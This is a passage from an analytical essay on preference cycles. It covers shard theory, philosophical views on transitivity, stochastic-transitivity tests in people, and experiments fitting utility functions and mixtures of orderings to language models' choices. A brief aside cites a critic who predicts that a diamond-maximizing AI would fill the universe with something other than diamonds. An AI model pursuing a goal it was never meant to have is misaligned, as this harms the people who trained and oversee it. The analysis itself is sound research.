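and the margins around a loop no longer have to add up to zero. Suppose that B is in a thicket, while A and C are on open ground. If one of the two places on offer has cover, the animal gives its drives equal weight. If neither does, it counts safety double:

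| Comparison | Cover on offer | Weights (food, safety, novelty) | Totals | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes | 1, 1, 1 | 15 and 14 | A |
| B and C | yes | 1, 1, 1 | 14 and 13 | B |
| C and A | no | 1, 2, 1 | 18 and 16 | C |

These are the same choices, with the same totals, as in the pooled experiment, but this animal would make them all at noon on the same day, and again the next day. Testing all three pairs at noon and again at dusk would tell the two animals apart.

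The weights don't have to change much. If safety has weight s when neither place has cover, A's total is 14 + s and C's is 8 + 5s, so the cycle appears when s is more than 1.5. An animal with larger margins between its options could tolerate larger changes without cycling.

In practice, it may be hard to keep the situation fixed, because the options are often part of it. Perhaps the animal reacts to any cover it can see, whether or not it could go there. In that case, the experimenter could remove the cycle by planting a bush next to the fork, since cover would then be in view for every pair and the weights would always be equal. If the cycle continued after the bush was planted, the weights would have to depend on the places on offer.

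Weights can also vary from option to option without causing a cycle. If novelty counts double whenever the animal thinks about C, because it has never been there, C's total is 20 no matter which place it is compared with. The animal then ranks the places C, A, B. A shard agent would score plans this way if it imagined them one at a time and each imagined future determined which shards were active. It would need to imagine the plans in the same situation each time, and its reaction to one plan could not affect its reaction to the next.

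If the weights can depend on the pair in any way, the animal could have any pattern of preferences. In each of the three pairs, at least one drive favors each place, so either place can win with suitable positive weights. A shard theory this flexible would fit a cycle and a ranking equally well. It would also be close to the list of situations and moves that Baker said would count as a failure.

### Do cycles come from changing values?

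Philosophers have a similar dispute about whether "better than" is transitive. Larry Temkin thinks it may not be. On what he calls the Essentially Comparative View, A can have one value when we compare it with B and another when we compare it with C, and he attributes cycles to this change in value. On the opposing Internal Aspects View, an option's value depends only on its own features, which he thinks makes "better than" transitive.

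Muñoz (2022) argues in *Sources of transitivity* that unchanging values guarantee transitivity if each option's value is a single number, but not if it is a list of numbers, one for each way in which the option is good. The lists could stay the same in every comparison while the rule for comparing them produced a cycle. One such rule is a majority vote, which favors the option that is better in more ways. Muñoz finds this an implausible way to combine values, since an option that is slightly better in two ways and vastly worse in a third would still win.

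One of Temkin's own examples has a more plausible rule. Of two fireplaces he was considering, the basic one seemed worth $800 and the better one seemed worth an extra $300, but $1,100 seemed too much to spend on a fireplace, so having none seemed better than having the better one. Muñoz points out that the costs and comforts never change here. The choice depends on cost when the difference in cost is large and on comfort otherwise, which is Tversky's threshold rule again.

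Muñoz treats a famous problem about populations in the same way. The problem involves 100 populations, each much larger than the one before but with slightly less happy members. Each seems better than the one before it, yet the first, where everyone has a wonderful life, seems better than the last, where life is barely worth living. If each population's average and total well-being are fixed, a rule that goes by the total unless the averages are very far apart produces this cycle.

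In another of Muñoz's cases, it is harder to say whether the values change. It concerns three possible worlds, in which different people exist:

| World | Alan's well-being | Betty's well-being | Chico's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | does not exist | 5 |
| Q | 5 | 20 | does not exist |
| R | does not exist | 5 | 20 |

Suppose one world is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for no one, counting only people who exist in both. Then P is better than Q because of Alan, Q is better than R because of Betty, and R is better than P because of Chico. We can say either that each world has a fixed list of values with a gap in it, and the rule skips the gaps, or that P's value changes from 10 next to Q to 5 next to R. Muñoz says these views "seem like notational variants", meaning two ways of writing the same thing.

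Muñoz still prefers the fixed lists, because a theory should have one dimension for each genuine way of being good. Q is good for Betty even when we compare it with P, and a theory that deletes her number leaves this out. But Muñoz allows that this may be wrong. The philosopher John Broome holds that two theories of value are equivalent if they always agree about which options are at least as good as which others. If he is right, there is no basis for choosing between the two descriptions.

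The foraging animal's cycles can be rewritten in the same way. When its three drives vote, the values are fixed and the rule isn't additive. But dividing each difference by its own size turns it into a vote, so the same choices also come from a weighted sum whose weights change with the pair:

| Comparison | Weights (food, safety, novelty) | Weighted differences | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1/5, 1/7, 1/3 | 1 − 1 + 1 | 1 |
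| B over C | 1/4, 1/3, 1/6 | 1 + 1 − 1 | 1 |
| C over A | 1/9, 1/4, 1/3 | −1 + 1 + 1 | 1 |

Conversely, the animal that counts safety double on open ground could have four fixed values for each place, including one for cover, and an unchanging rule that checks for cover before adding up the other three. Muñoz gives a cruder method for any cycle that arises from fixed values. In each pair, one option gets 0, and the other gets 1 if it is better, −1 if it is worse and 0 if the two are equal.

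A cycle in an agent's choices therefore doesn't show whether its weights are changing or its rule is non-additive. In an animal or a neural network, though, the mechanism may match one description better than the other. If an experimenter could record the part of the animal that responds to safety, that part might respond more strongly to A when A is next to C than when A is next to B. The cheese-tracking channels that Mini and colleagues found suggest that such measurements are possible, at least in a small network.

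### Would shards settle into one utility function?

Turner thinks that a shard agent capable of understanding and changing itself would tend to remove such inconsistencies. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a story by Turner with admittedly invented details, describes an AI that developers train to value diamonds. The AI develops several shards that are active in different situations, including one for acquiring diamonds and another for looking at them. When diamonds are nearby, the second shard might make the AI stay to look at them and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. Acquiring those first and then coming back to look at the others would serve both shards, so both have a reason to support a change. The shards agree on a "values handshake" and merge into one utility function that applies in every situation.

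Like the stamp collector, the animal that counts safety double on open ground could go in a circle, from A to C to B and back to A. If every move uses up some food and exposes it to some danger, it ends up worse off on food and safety and no better off on novelty. With fixed weights it would stop circling, so it has a similar reason to change.

This argument supports fixing the weights, but not any particular choice of weights. Equal weights rank A first, as the food drive favors, and doubling the weight on safety ranks B first, as the safety drive favors. Either choice would end the wasted trips. In Turner's story, only the shards active during the handshake take part in it. Baker's agent might therefore settle on one utility function if it worked out its values in front of a mirror and quite a different one if it did so next to a doughnut.

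It is also unclear whether the merger would produce what the shards favored. In the discussion of *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, a critic predicts that an agent optimizing the merged function would probably fill the universe with something that isn't diamond. The reply is that a strong diamond shard would foresee this and bid against adopting that function. That seems right if the shard can foresee the result, but a shard that began as a simple tendency to approach diamonds might not be able to.

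The animal could also avoid going in circles without a utility function, by refusing to move unless all its drives agreed. It would then never leave A.

A handshake also requires an agent that can predict how its own shards will act and then rewrite them. Brown and Young's agents were small networks trained to walk through mazes and could not do this, yet one score per object predicted most of their choices. So choices that nearly fit a single ranking are little evidence that a trained agent's shards have negotiated one.

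## Language models that cycle: several orderings used in turn

An agent could also use one drive at a time. Suppose that each time the foraging animal chooses between two places, one of its three drives, drawn at random, alone determines its choice. The animal is then a mixture, meaning a chooser that has several complete orderings and uses a randomly drawn one for each choice.

If each drive is in control a third of the time, the animal picks A over B two times in three, when food or novelty is in control. It picks B over C equally often, when food or safety is in control, and C over A equally often, when safety or novelty is. The majority choices therefore form a cycle that becomes clearer with more trials, even though each individual choice follows a drive with consistent preferences.

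The animal's preferences would not cycle if it averaged the drives' values before choosing, because an average is a weighted sum with equal weights. Taking turns averages only the drives' choices, and a choice, like a vote, doesn't show how much more the drive valued the option it chose. Over many turns, the animal most often chooses the option that most of its drives prefer, as in May's majority vote.

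Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) give an everyday example in *Transitivity of Preferences*. A student regularly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places, and finds that she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. She explains that she always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching, and that she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking is consistent on any one day.

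### Three conditions on choice frequencies

P(A, B) is the probability that a chooser picks A when the options are A and B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least ½, then P(A, C) is also at least ½. Strong stochastic transitivity, the stricter condition that Tversky noted, requires in the same case that P(A, C) be at least the larger of P(A, B) and P(B, C).

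A mixture can violate both, as the animal and the adviser do. But any mixture of strict orders must satisfy the triangle condition:

1 ≤ P(A, B) + P(B, C) + P(C, A) ≤ 2.

In any strict order, either one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" are true, because all three or none would make a cycle. The sum of the three probabilities is the weighted average of the number of true statements over the orders in the mixture, so it lies between 1 and 2 whatever the weights.

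Each of the animal's three drives makes two of the three statements true, which puts the animal exactly at the upper limit of two-thirds. Taking turns between strict orders can't explain a cycle whose three links each hold more than two-thirds of the time. The limit is higher for longer cycles. With four options, any order can make at most three of the four links true, so each link could hold up to three-quarters of the time.

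The triangle condition can also fail when there is no majority cycle. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, an adviser picks the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90%, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70%. These choices look more orderly than a cycle, but an adviser who always picked the nearer place could not produce them by any pattern of moving around campus. If the adviser is nearer to the alumni center than the library 90% of the time, and nearer to the library than the coffee shop 90% of the time, then the adviser must be nearer to the alumni center than the coffee shop at least 80% of the time.

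| Chooser | P(A, B) | P(B, C) | P(C, A) | Sum | Weak | Strong | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal adding its drives, with logistic errors | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 1.58 | holds | holds | holds |
| Animal whose drives take turns | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | fails | fails | holds |
| The friend's adviser | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 2.10 | holds | fails | fails |

### Seven language models

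Chawla and colleagues tested whether several orderings could explain the choices of seven open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. They used four tasks with 50 items each. Two tasks called for judgment, asking the models to pick the funnier of two jokes and to choose which of two people a runaway car should hit. The people in the car task came from the Moral Machine, a large survey about self-driving cars. The other two tasks had right answers, asking for the more populous of two US cities and the isotope with the longer half-life of two.

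Each task had 1,225 pairs. The models saw every pair repeatedly under four versions of the instructions, which varied in wording and in whether they assigned the model a role, such as a professional comedian. Each item was listed first half of the time, and the labels were random letters, so that a bias toward the first option or the letter A could not be mistaken for a preference.

Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single ordering with random noise could explain the answers. If each item has one score, and independent noise of the same kind affects every score, the choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. They measured how far the observed frequencies fell short of this on average. Some shortfall arises by chance, so they compared it with the shortfall in 1,000 simulated data sets from a single-ordering model fitted to the same answers. The real shortfall was significantly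 larger in nearly all cases. It was still larger when they analyzed one version of the instructions and one presentation order at a time, which rules out pooling across prompts as the cause.

The excess ranged from about 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to about 9 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. An excess doesn't have to involve a cycle, as the friend's adviser shows, but some did. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

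Next, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five orderings to each model's answers. Each ordering gives every item a score, and the logistic curve turns the difference between two scores into a choice probability. Each ordering also has its own rate of coin tosses, because models' answers sometimes include a statement that the pick is random. The researchers counted the orderings in each fit using an effective number, which accounts for how often the mixture uses each one. Two orderings used equally often count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4.

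| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

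(An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge well.)

These numbers are less precise than their decimals suggest. DeepSeek-R1 14B's 4.89 on the moral dilemmas is almost at the maximum the method allowed. On artificial data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five, so 4.89 is safer to treat as evidence of many orderings than as an exact count.

To check that the extra orderings weren't just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the hidden answers, repeating this for each fifth. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. On jokes and city populations, it gained little or nothing. Chawla and colleagues say this is because the fits there were close to a single ordering, but their table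 includes 4.86 orderings for OLMo 3 7B on cities and 3.12 for Gemma 4 31B on jokes. Some of the orderings in these fits apparently do little to predict new choices.

The table also has nine entries close to 1. In those cases, the model's answers failed the test for a single ordering with even noise, but the mixture hardly used a second ordering. So something other than multiple orderings must account for at least some of the failures. Perhaps the models make more mistakes on some pairs than their scores would predict.

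### Why the mixture can cycle

Let uₖ(x) be the score of option x in ordering k, and let πₖ be the share of choices that ordering k decides. Leaving out the coin tosses, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x, y) = π₁σ(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + πₙσ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)),

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) is the logistic function. Option x wins a majority if this is more than ½. The shares add up to 1, so one can subtract ½ from each σ, and x wins exactly when

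π₁[σ(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) − ½] + … + πₙ[σ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) − ½] > 0.

This is Tversky's additive difference model, with the difference function φₖ(d) = πₖ(σ(d) − ½). The function is increasing and continuous, and it is odd because σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d). If choices under ordering k are made by coin toss with probability αₖ, the function is multiplied by 1 − αₖ but keeps its shape.

That shape is a soft version of the cap on differences. It is almost straight near zero and levels off at πₖ/2, so large differences count for less than their full size. If the foraging animal's nine values are the scores and its drives have equal shares, it picks A over B 65% of the time, B over C 65% and C over A 64%. If every value is a tenth as large, all the differences fall on the nearly straight part of the curve, and the three figures become 51.0%, 50.9% and 48.7%. The majorities then follow the ranking A, B, C, as a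 weighted sum would. So a mixture of very noisy orderings behaves much like an agent that adds up its drives.

Because the function is curved, Tversky's theorem guarantees that a mixture of three or more such orderings has a cycle among some possible options, though these may not be among the 50 on the list. With two orderings, the result depends on whether their functions match. They match if the shares and coin-toss rates are equal, and then no majority cycle is possible. With unequal shares, the functions level off at different heights, and cycles can appear:

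| Ordering | Share | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 40% | 6 | 3 | 0 |

This chooser picks x over y 54% of the time, y over z 54%, and z over x 53%. The cycle is possible only because each ordering is noisy. If neither had any noise, the first would decide every majority.

Mixtures of this kind still satisfy the triangle condition, because adding independent random noise to every option's score can produce the logistic curve, and the noisy scores always form an order. The triangle condition would therefore test the proposal more directly than strong stochastic transitivity. A failure of strong stochastic transitivity counts against a single noisy ordering, but it doesn't show that a mixture can account for the choices.

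### Do several orderings mean several values?

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model is a "parliament of thoughts". Its training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values, and its later training uses feedback from many people who may judge the same comparison differently. If they are right, each fitted ordering might look like a moral outlook that somebody could hold.

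Two of the orderings found in people's survey answers can be interpreted as outlooks. One, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women. The other, with 26%, protects doctors, executives and others of high status who are obeying the law. The remaining 15% resembles neither. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering is similar to the first. But Gemma 3 12B's orderings are hard to interpret as any outlook, since one of them spares a pregnant woman and sacrifices a child in a stroller. The survey pooled answers from many people, so finding several orderings there is much less surprising than finding them in one model.

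The factual tasks are a bigger problem for this reading. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers produced three orderings. The dominant one put Denver 41st, and the other two, with 41% of the weight between them, put it third. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", meaning persistent mistakes about particular items, and reserve "value pluralism" for the moral dilemmas and jokes. The distinction is sensible, but it comes from the subject of the questions. The statistical pattern is the same in both cases, so it can't show that a model's moral choices reflect several values rather than confusion about what it values.

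It also cannot rule out a single scale with correlated noise, as Chawla and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose each of the foraging animal's drives gives 2 points to its favorite place, 1 to the next and 0 to the last, so that every place averages 1 point. One could describe the animal as having a single scale on which all three places tie, plus noise that shifts the three scores together in one of three patterns. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) cites a 1960 result that the two descriptions are always equivalent. Any mixture of orders is also a model with one average score per option and noise that need not be independent.

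The formula for the mixture could also describe a chooser that compares two options on every drive, flattens each difference, adds them up, and chooses with the resulting probability. This chooser would have the same choice frequencies as a mixture, but its drives would act together in every choice instead of taking turns. The fitted model uses only the number of wins in each pair, so its fit can't show which process produced the choices.

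Further evidence for the orderings would have to come from outside these counts. Chawla and colleagues note that nothing besides the choices has yet confirmed them, and suggest examining the reasoning that models write before answering or the activity inside the network. If an ordering that protects children were real, the written reasoning might cite children's vulnerability when that ordering decided the answer. Another test would be to ask about several pairs in one conversation and see whether the answers tend to come from the same ordering.

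### The dispute about people

Psychologists have had a similar argument about Tversky's gambles. Switching between consistent rankings can produce a majority cycle, so Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle condition instead of looking for such cycles. Six of Tversky's eight participants had choice frequencies outside the range this condition allows, but only one by a statistically significant amount.

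They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair, for three sets of gambles: Tversky's at 2007 prices, a set with equal average payouts, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and movie rentals. Of the 54 sets of choices, only two violated the triangle condition significantly, both from the same student. The test was fairly sensitive, detecting the violation 77% of the time in simulations with 1,000 randomly chosen sets of probabilities that no mixture could produce.

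Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, replied that the triangle condition can hold even if a person never gives a consistent set of answers. For example, two people might each go through the three pairs 100 times. The first ranks the options ABC 33 times, CAB 33 times and BCA 34 times. The second always answers in a cycle, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A 66 times, and the reverse 34 times. Both people make each of those three choices about two-thirds of the time, so both satisfy the triangle condition, and only the pattern of answers within each pass distinguishes them.

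These patterns also depend on how long each ordering stays in use. If the foraging animal draws a new drive for every choice, 8 in 27 passes, or about 30%, contain the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. If it keeps one drive for a whole pass, no pass contains the cycle. The overall choice frequencies are the same in both cases.

Regenwetter and colleagues' statistical test assumes that a person's answers are independent of one another, as they would be if each came from a new draw. They put other gambles between the repeated questions to make independence more likely. Birnbaum checked their data and found that, for 15 of the 18 students, answers tended to agree less between passes through the questions that were farther apart in time. If the answers were independent, the chance of such a lopsided result would be about 0.4%. People's preferences seem to drift, or at least to last longer than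 one question.

Birnbaum's own method estimates slips from repeated questions and assumes that a person keeps the same preferences throughout a pass. If the chance of a slip on a pair is e, the person will answer the same question differently on two occasions with probability 2e(1 − e). A reversal rate of 18% therefore implies a slip rate of 10%.

Despite these objections, Birnbaum agreed that there was very little evidence for the cycles Tversky had reported. Most students in the newer experiment seemed to have one consistent ranking and to make occasional mistakes. One student, a possible exception, gave the same cycle of four gambles on 12 of 20 passes. If each choice had come from a consistent ranking drawn independently, that cycle would be expected on at most 32% of passes. But a cycle could have appeared in any of the five sets of four gambles, so this one could still be chance.

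The evidence was stronger for the gambles that Butler and Pogrebna designed. In the three sets where Birnbaum later found convincing cycles, the estimated shares of people with truly cyclic preferences were 51%, 34% and 38%. The estimate assumes that people kept the same ranking throughout a pass. If they did, a mixture of consistent rankings would not explain these results.

### Evidence from response times

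Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times to tell cyclic preferences from noise. People usually answer faster and make fewer mistakes when they have a stronger preference, so a slow answer is more likely to be a mistake. Under their rule, a person prefers A to B if the person picked A at least as often as B within every time limit, and more often within some limit. They proved that the rule never gives the wrong preference if the noise averages to zero and a stronger preference at the moment of choice always brings a faster answer.

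When the foraging animal's drives take turns, it picks C over A two-thirds of the time, because C leads by 4 points on safety and 3 on novelty. It picks A the other third of the time, because A leads by 9 on food. If larger leads bring faster answers, all the fastest choices are for A, so the rule doesn't count C as preferred. The majority choice also fails the rule in the other two pairs, where the largest leads are safety's 7 for B over A and novelty's 6 for C over B. The choice frequencies still form a cycle, but the rule doesn't count any of its links as a preference.

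Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the rule to two earlier experiments, with 60 and 30 participants, in which people chose repeatedly between gambles. They looked at loops of gambles in which the rule established a preference at every link. On average, 19% of these loops in the first experiment and 14% in the second were cycles. One participant had these preferences:

| Preferred gamble | Other gamble | How often chosen |
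|---|---|---|
| $400 with a 41% chance | $425 with a 38% chance | 65% |
| $425 with a 38% chance | $450 with a 35% chance | 90% |
| $450 with a 35% chance | $400 with a 41% chance | 60% |

All three choices passed the test. The frequencies also add up to 2.15, which is more than the triangle condition allows, though with only 20 choices per pair the excess could be due to chance. Another participant had a majority cycle at 55%, 80% and 60%, but the last link failed the test, so that cycle may have been due to noise.

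Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model with consistent preferences, stable or changing, can explain the cycles that pass the test. This conclusion is slightly too strong because it assumes a relationship between strength of preference and speed of choice. If the foraging animal chose equally fast whichever drive it followed and however large the difference between the options, its choices would pass the test at every link in the cycle, even though each one followed a consistent drive. Many experiments support the relationship in general, but it could fail for a person whose motives produce choices at different speeds.

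Whether people's preferences cycle also depends on how the options are displayed. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments in which some people violated transitivity even when tested with the statistical method that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. Preferences were transitive much more often when the display made it easier to evaluate each option as a whole, as Tversky's distinction between evaluating options one at a time and comparing them attribute by attribute would suggest.

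## Language models that rarely cycle: what the absence shows

Chawla and colleagues tested seven language models and found that a single noisy ranking couldn't fully explain the answers in nearly any task. Other researchers have found models whose choices rarely form a cycle, and some of these researchers conclude that such a model has a utility function, which assigns each option a number, with higher numbers preferred.

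### Portfolios

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster asked 12 models to choose between pairs of imaginary investment portfolios. They described each portfolio by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and told the model to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked each question again with the labels swapped and averaged the results to cancel any bias toward one label.

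They then took sets of three portfolios where the model preferred a to b and b to c, and checked whether it also preferred a to c. A model choosing at random would pass half of these checks. Eleven of the models passed between 95.7% and 100%. The twelfth, Claude 4.5 Haiku, passed only 85.7%, although the paper's text gives 95.7% as the lowest score. Rewording the question lowered some models' scores to about 89%.

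Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models rank portfolios much as "textbook rational agents" would. They limit this conclusion to one-letter answers about portfolios, given without any reasoning first. The strength of a preference was less stable than its direction. Adding a third portfolio worse than both others often changed how strongly a model favored one of the original two.

The utility function they fitted to each model is itself a weighted sum. A portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ has the value

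V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where the first part favors high returns, the second mostly penalizes risk, and β sets the weight of the second part. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 8% and 25%. Qwen 3 14B has a β of about 0.0033, which gives them values of 4.6 and 5.7, so it should take the riskier one. Ministral 3 8B has a β of about 0.0114, which gives 3.6 and 0.1, so it should take the safer one.

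Buchanan and Foster also trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have particular values of β. The copies passed 100% and 95.8% of the transitivity checks. Changing this weight changed the models' attitude to risk but produced few cycles, as one would expect of a weighted sum. But the good fit doesn't show that the models evaluate return and risk separately, because many different sets of drives could produce the same totals.

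### Kayaks and asteroids

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on a much wider range of options. They used 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation", and asked each model which of two it would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. More capable models, as measured by the general-knowledge test MMLU, had far fewer cycles. For the largest models, less than 1% of randomly sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin toss.

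Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models increasingly resemble "an agent with a well-defined utility function" and have developed coherent value systems. But cycles could become rarer in larger models because their choices are less noisy, even if the number of drives stays the same. The foraging animal with equal weights and logistic errors produced a cycle in about 13% of single passes. If all its values tripled and the errors stayed the same, the rate would fall to about 0.4%, with the same three drives and the same ranking. Larger models did choose more decisively in this experiment, which by itself would make cycles rarer.

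Random triples from such a list are also an easy test to pass. If a model has to rank a kayak, $500,000 and an asteroid impact, almost any drive it might have will rank the asteroid last. When every drive ranks the same option last, even a majority vote among the drives can't produce a cycle.

### Later tests

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had them start on whatever they chose. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, and most of the questions were real ones from Quora. In another, they chose between work tasks from various occupations.

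More capable models again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 on the questions. Part of the trend came from position bias, because models that strongly favored one position also tended to cycle more. Removing the six most biased models weakened the correlation on the questions to −0.60. On the work tasks, removing the seven most biased models left a correlation of −0.25, which was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues still prefer the figures that include every model, because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. Including every model is reasonable for judging reliability, but a habit of picking the first option is weak evidence about a model's drives.

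A test with moral choices found much less order. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), Wasson, Song and colleagues showed five models pairs of wrongful acts and asked which was worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness or loyalty. Every model faced 12 sets of 21 pairs, covering six levels of severity in two presentation orders. The researchers read the choice probabilities directly, before the model could do any reasoning.

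The majority choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. Swapping the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

This result is closer to the low-cycle studies than it looks. Seven acts make 35 triples, and a single cycle makes the whole set fail. If the triples were independent, a cycle rate of only about 1.5% per triple would make 40% of the sets fail. This is a rough estimate, because some triples share pairs and so aren't independent.

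When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking that didn't match the ranking from any single set. Averaging can hide cycles if they run in different directions in different sets. The two low-cycle studies averaged over the order of the options, which is safer because a cycle that depends on the options themselves would still appear when the labels are swapped.

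### One utility function or one goal

A utility function that fits a model's choices predicts which option the model will pick, but it doesn't show what produces the choice. The foraging animal has a utility function too, even though its choices come from adding up three separate drives.

Wang and colleagues' analysis has the same structure. They labeled the questions on 15 features and estimated how much each feature changed a question's rating on the Elo scale, which is used in chess. Across all the models, high potential for a helpful answer added 204 points, and a high chance that the asker would dislike an honest answer subtracted 310. A question with both features would be rated 106 points lower than an otherwise similar question with neither, and would win against it about 35% of the time. The formula puts the questions in a single order even though it adds up 15 separate features.

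Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate an option's utility from a network's internal activity, and the probes worked better in larger models. This suggests that the utilities are more than a summary of the models' answers. But a linear probe takes a weighted sum of many internal numbers, so it could recover the total from several separate drives as easily as from one.

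If a model pursued its highest-ranked outcomes as goals, the ranking should affect more than its answers to forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman used outcomes with high and low fitted utilities as incentives, and found no reliable difference in the quality of the models' work across 8,400 blind comparisons. The models seem not to have worked any harder for the outcomes they ranked highly.

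*Incoherent Values?* also questions whether a utility function fitted to one set of statements extends to new ones. The experiment used seven versions of each statement, the original plus three worse and three better. Models looked less coherent on these than earlier studies had suggested, so even the claim that one utility function describes a model may hold only for the options tested.

### How much a lack of cycles counts

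Apart from ties and errors, neither a single drive nor a fixed-weight sum of several drives produces cycles, so finding none doesn't favor one over the other. It counts only against rules that would have produced cycles on the options tested.

Three drives that vote, with random and independent rankings, produce a cycle in 1 of every 18 triples. The chance that they produce none in ten separate triples is (17/18)¹⁰, or 56%. With 40 triples it is 10%. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that one drive, a weighted sum of several drives, and a vote among three are equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

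| Triples without a cycle | One drive | Weighted sum | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| 40 | 48% | 48% | 5% |
| 100 | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.2% |

The observer becomes more confident that there is only one drive, but only because voting becomes less likely. However many triples the observer checks, the probability of a single drive never rises above 50%, because the probability of a weighted sum rises just as much.

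The evidence is even weaker if the drives tend to agree. Suppose three voting drives rank the options independently in a sixth of all triples, and agree on the best or worst option in the rest. They would produce a cycle in 0.9% of triples, within the range that Mazeika and colleagues found for the largest models.

The portfolio experiment provides almost no evidence about voting, because each portfolio had only two attributes and two drives can't produce a strict cycle by voting. Two drives can produce one under a threshold rule, but only among three options that they rank in exactly opposite orders. In a third of the pairs that Buchanan and Foster used for this test, one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk, so no triple containing such a pair could have produced a cycle under that rule. The remaining triples are evidence against a threshold rule, provided that its threshold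 falls between the smaller and larger differences in the triple.

### A committee with vetoes

An agent can also have several drives that neither add up nor produce cycles. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, proposed modeling some agents as committees that swap what they have for something else only if at least one member gains and none loses. Such a committee can never return to where it started, because a member who had gained would have to lose that gain along the way.

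The foraging animal that won't move unless all its drives agree is a committee of this kind, so it stays at A, B or C, wherever it starts. Suppose it discovers a fourth place, D, which scores 11 for food, 2 for safety and 5 for novelty. D scores one point higher than A on every drive, so an animal at A moves to D. An animal at B stays because D is less safe, and so does an animal at C. The animal favors the place it is already in, even though none of its drives is a preference for staying put.

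The animal has a gap in its preferences between A and B, rather than a tie. If A and B were tied, any improvement to A would make the animal leave B. But D is better than A in every way, and the animal at B still refuses it. No utility function can describe this, because B would need the same number as both A and D, while D would need a higher number than A.

An animal with a single drive might also stay at B if moving took effort. We could distinguish the two by adding food to D. With enough food there, the single-drive animal would move, but the committee would stay at B however much food was added, as long as D was less safe than B.

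In a forced choice, the animal can't keep what it has, so it needs another way to decide between options that its committee of drives leaves unranked. It always picks D over A. If it tosses a coin for each of the other two pairs, a quarter of the time it will pick A over B and B over D, creating a cycle. This cycle can run in only one direction, whereas coin tosses among three tied options can produce cycles in either direction. If the animal instead decides the unranked pairs by food alone, it never cycles, and its choices match those of an animal that cares only about food.

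Language models may have gaps like these. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always took the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and always took the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They interpret the repeated "A" as expressing indifference, and models' choices did fit a utility function better when the researchers treated such answers as ties. But a model that was exactly indifferent at $3,000 should take the money at $3,100. If it kept answering "A" over a wide range of amounts, a gap would be the better explanation.

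*Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had an equal preference or that it depends, instead of choosing an option. When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave these neutral answers 48% to 100% of the time. A forced choice would have recorded all of these as preferences.

### Filling the gaps by contract

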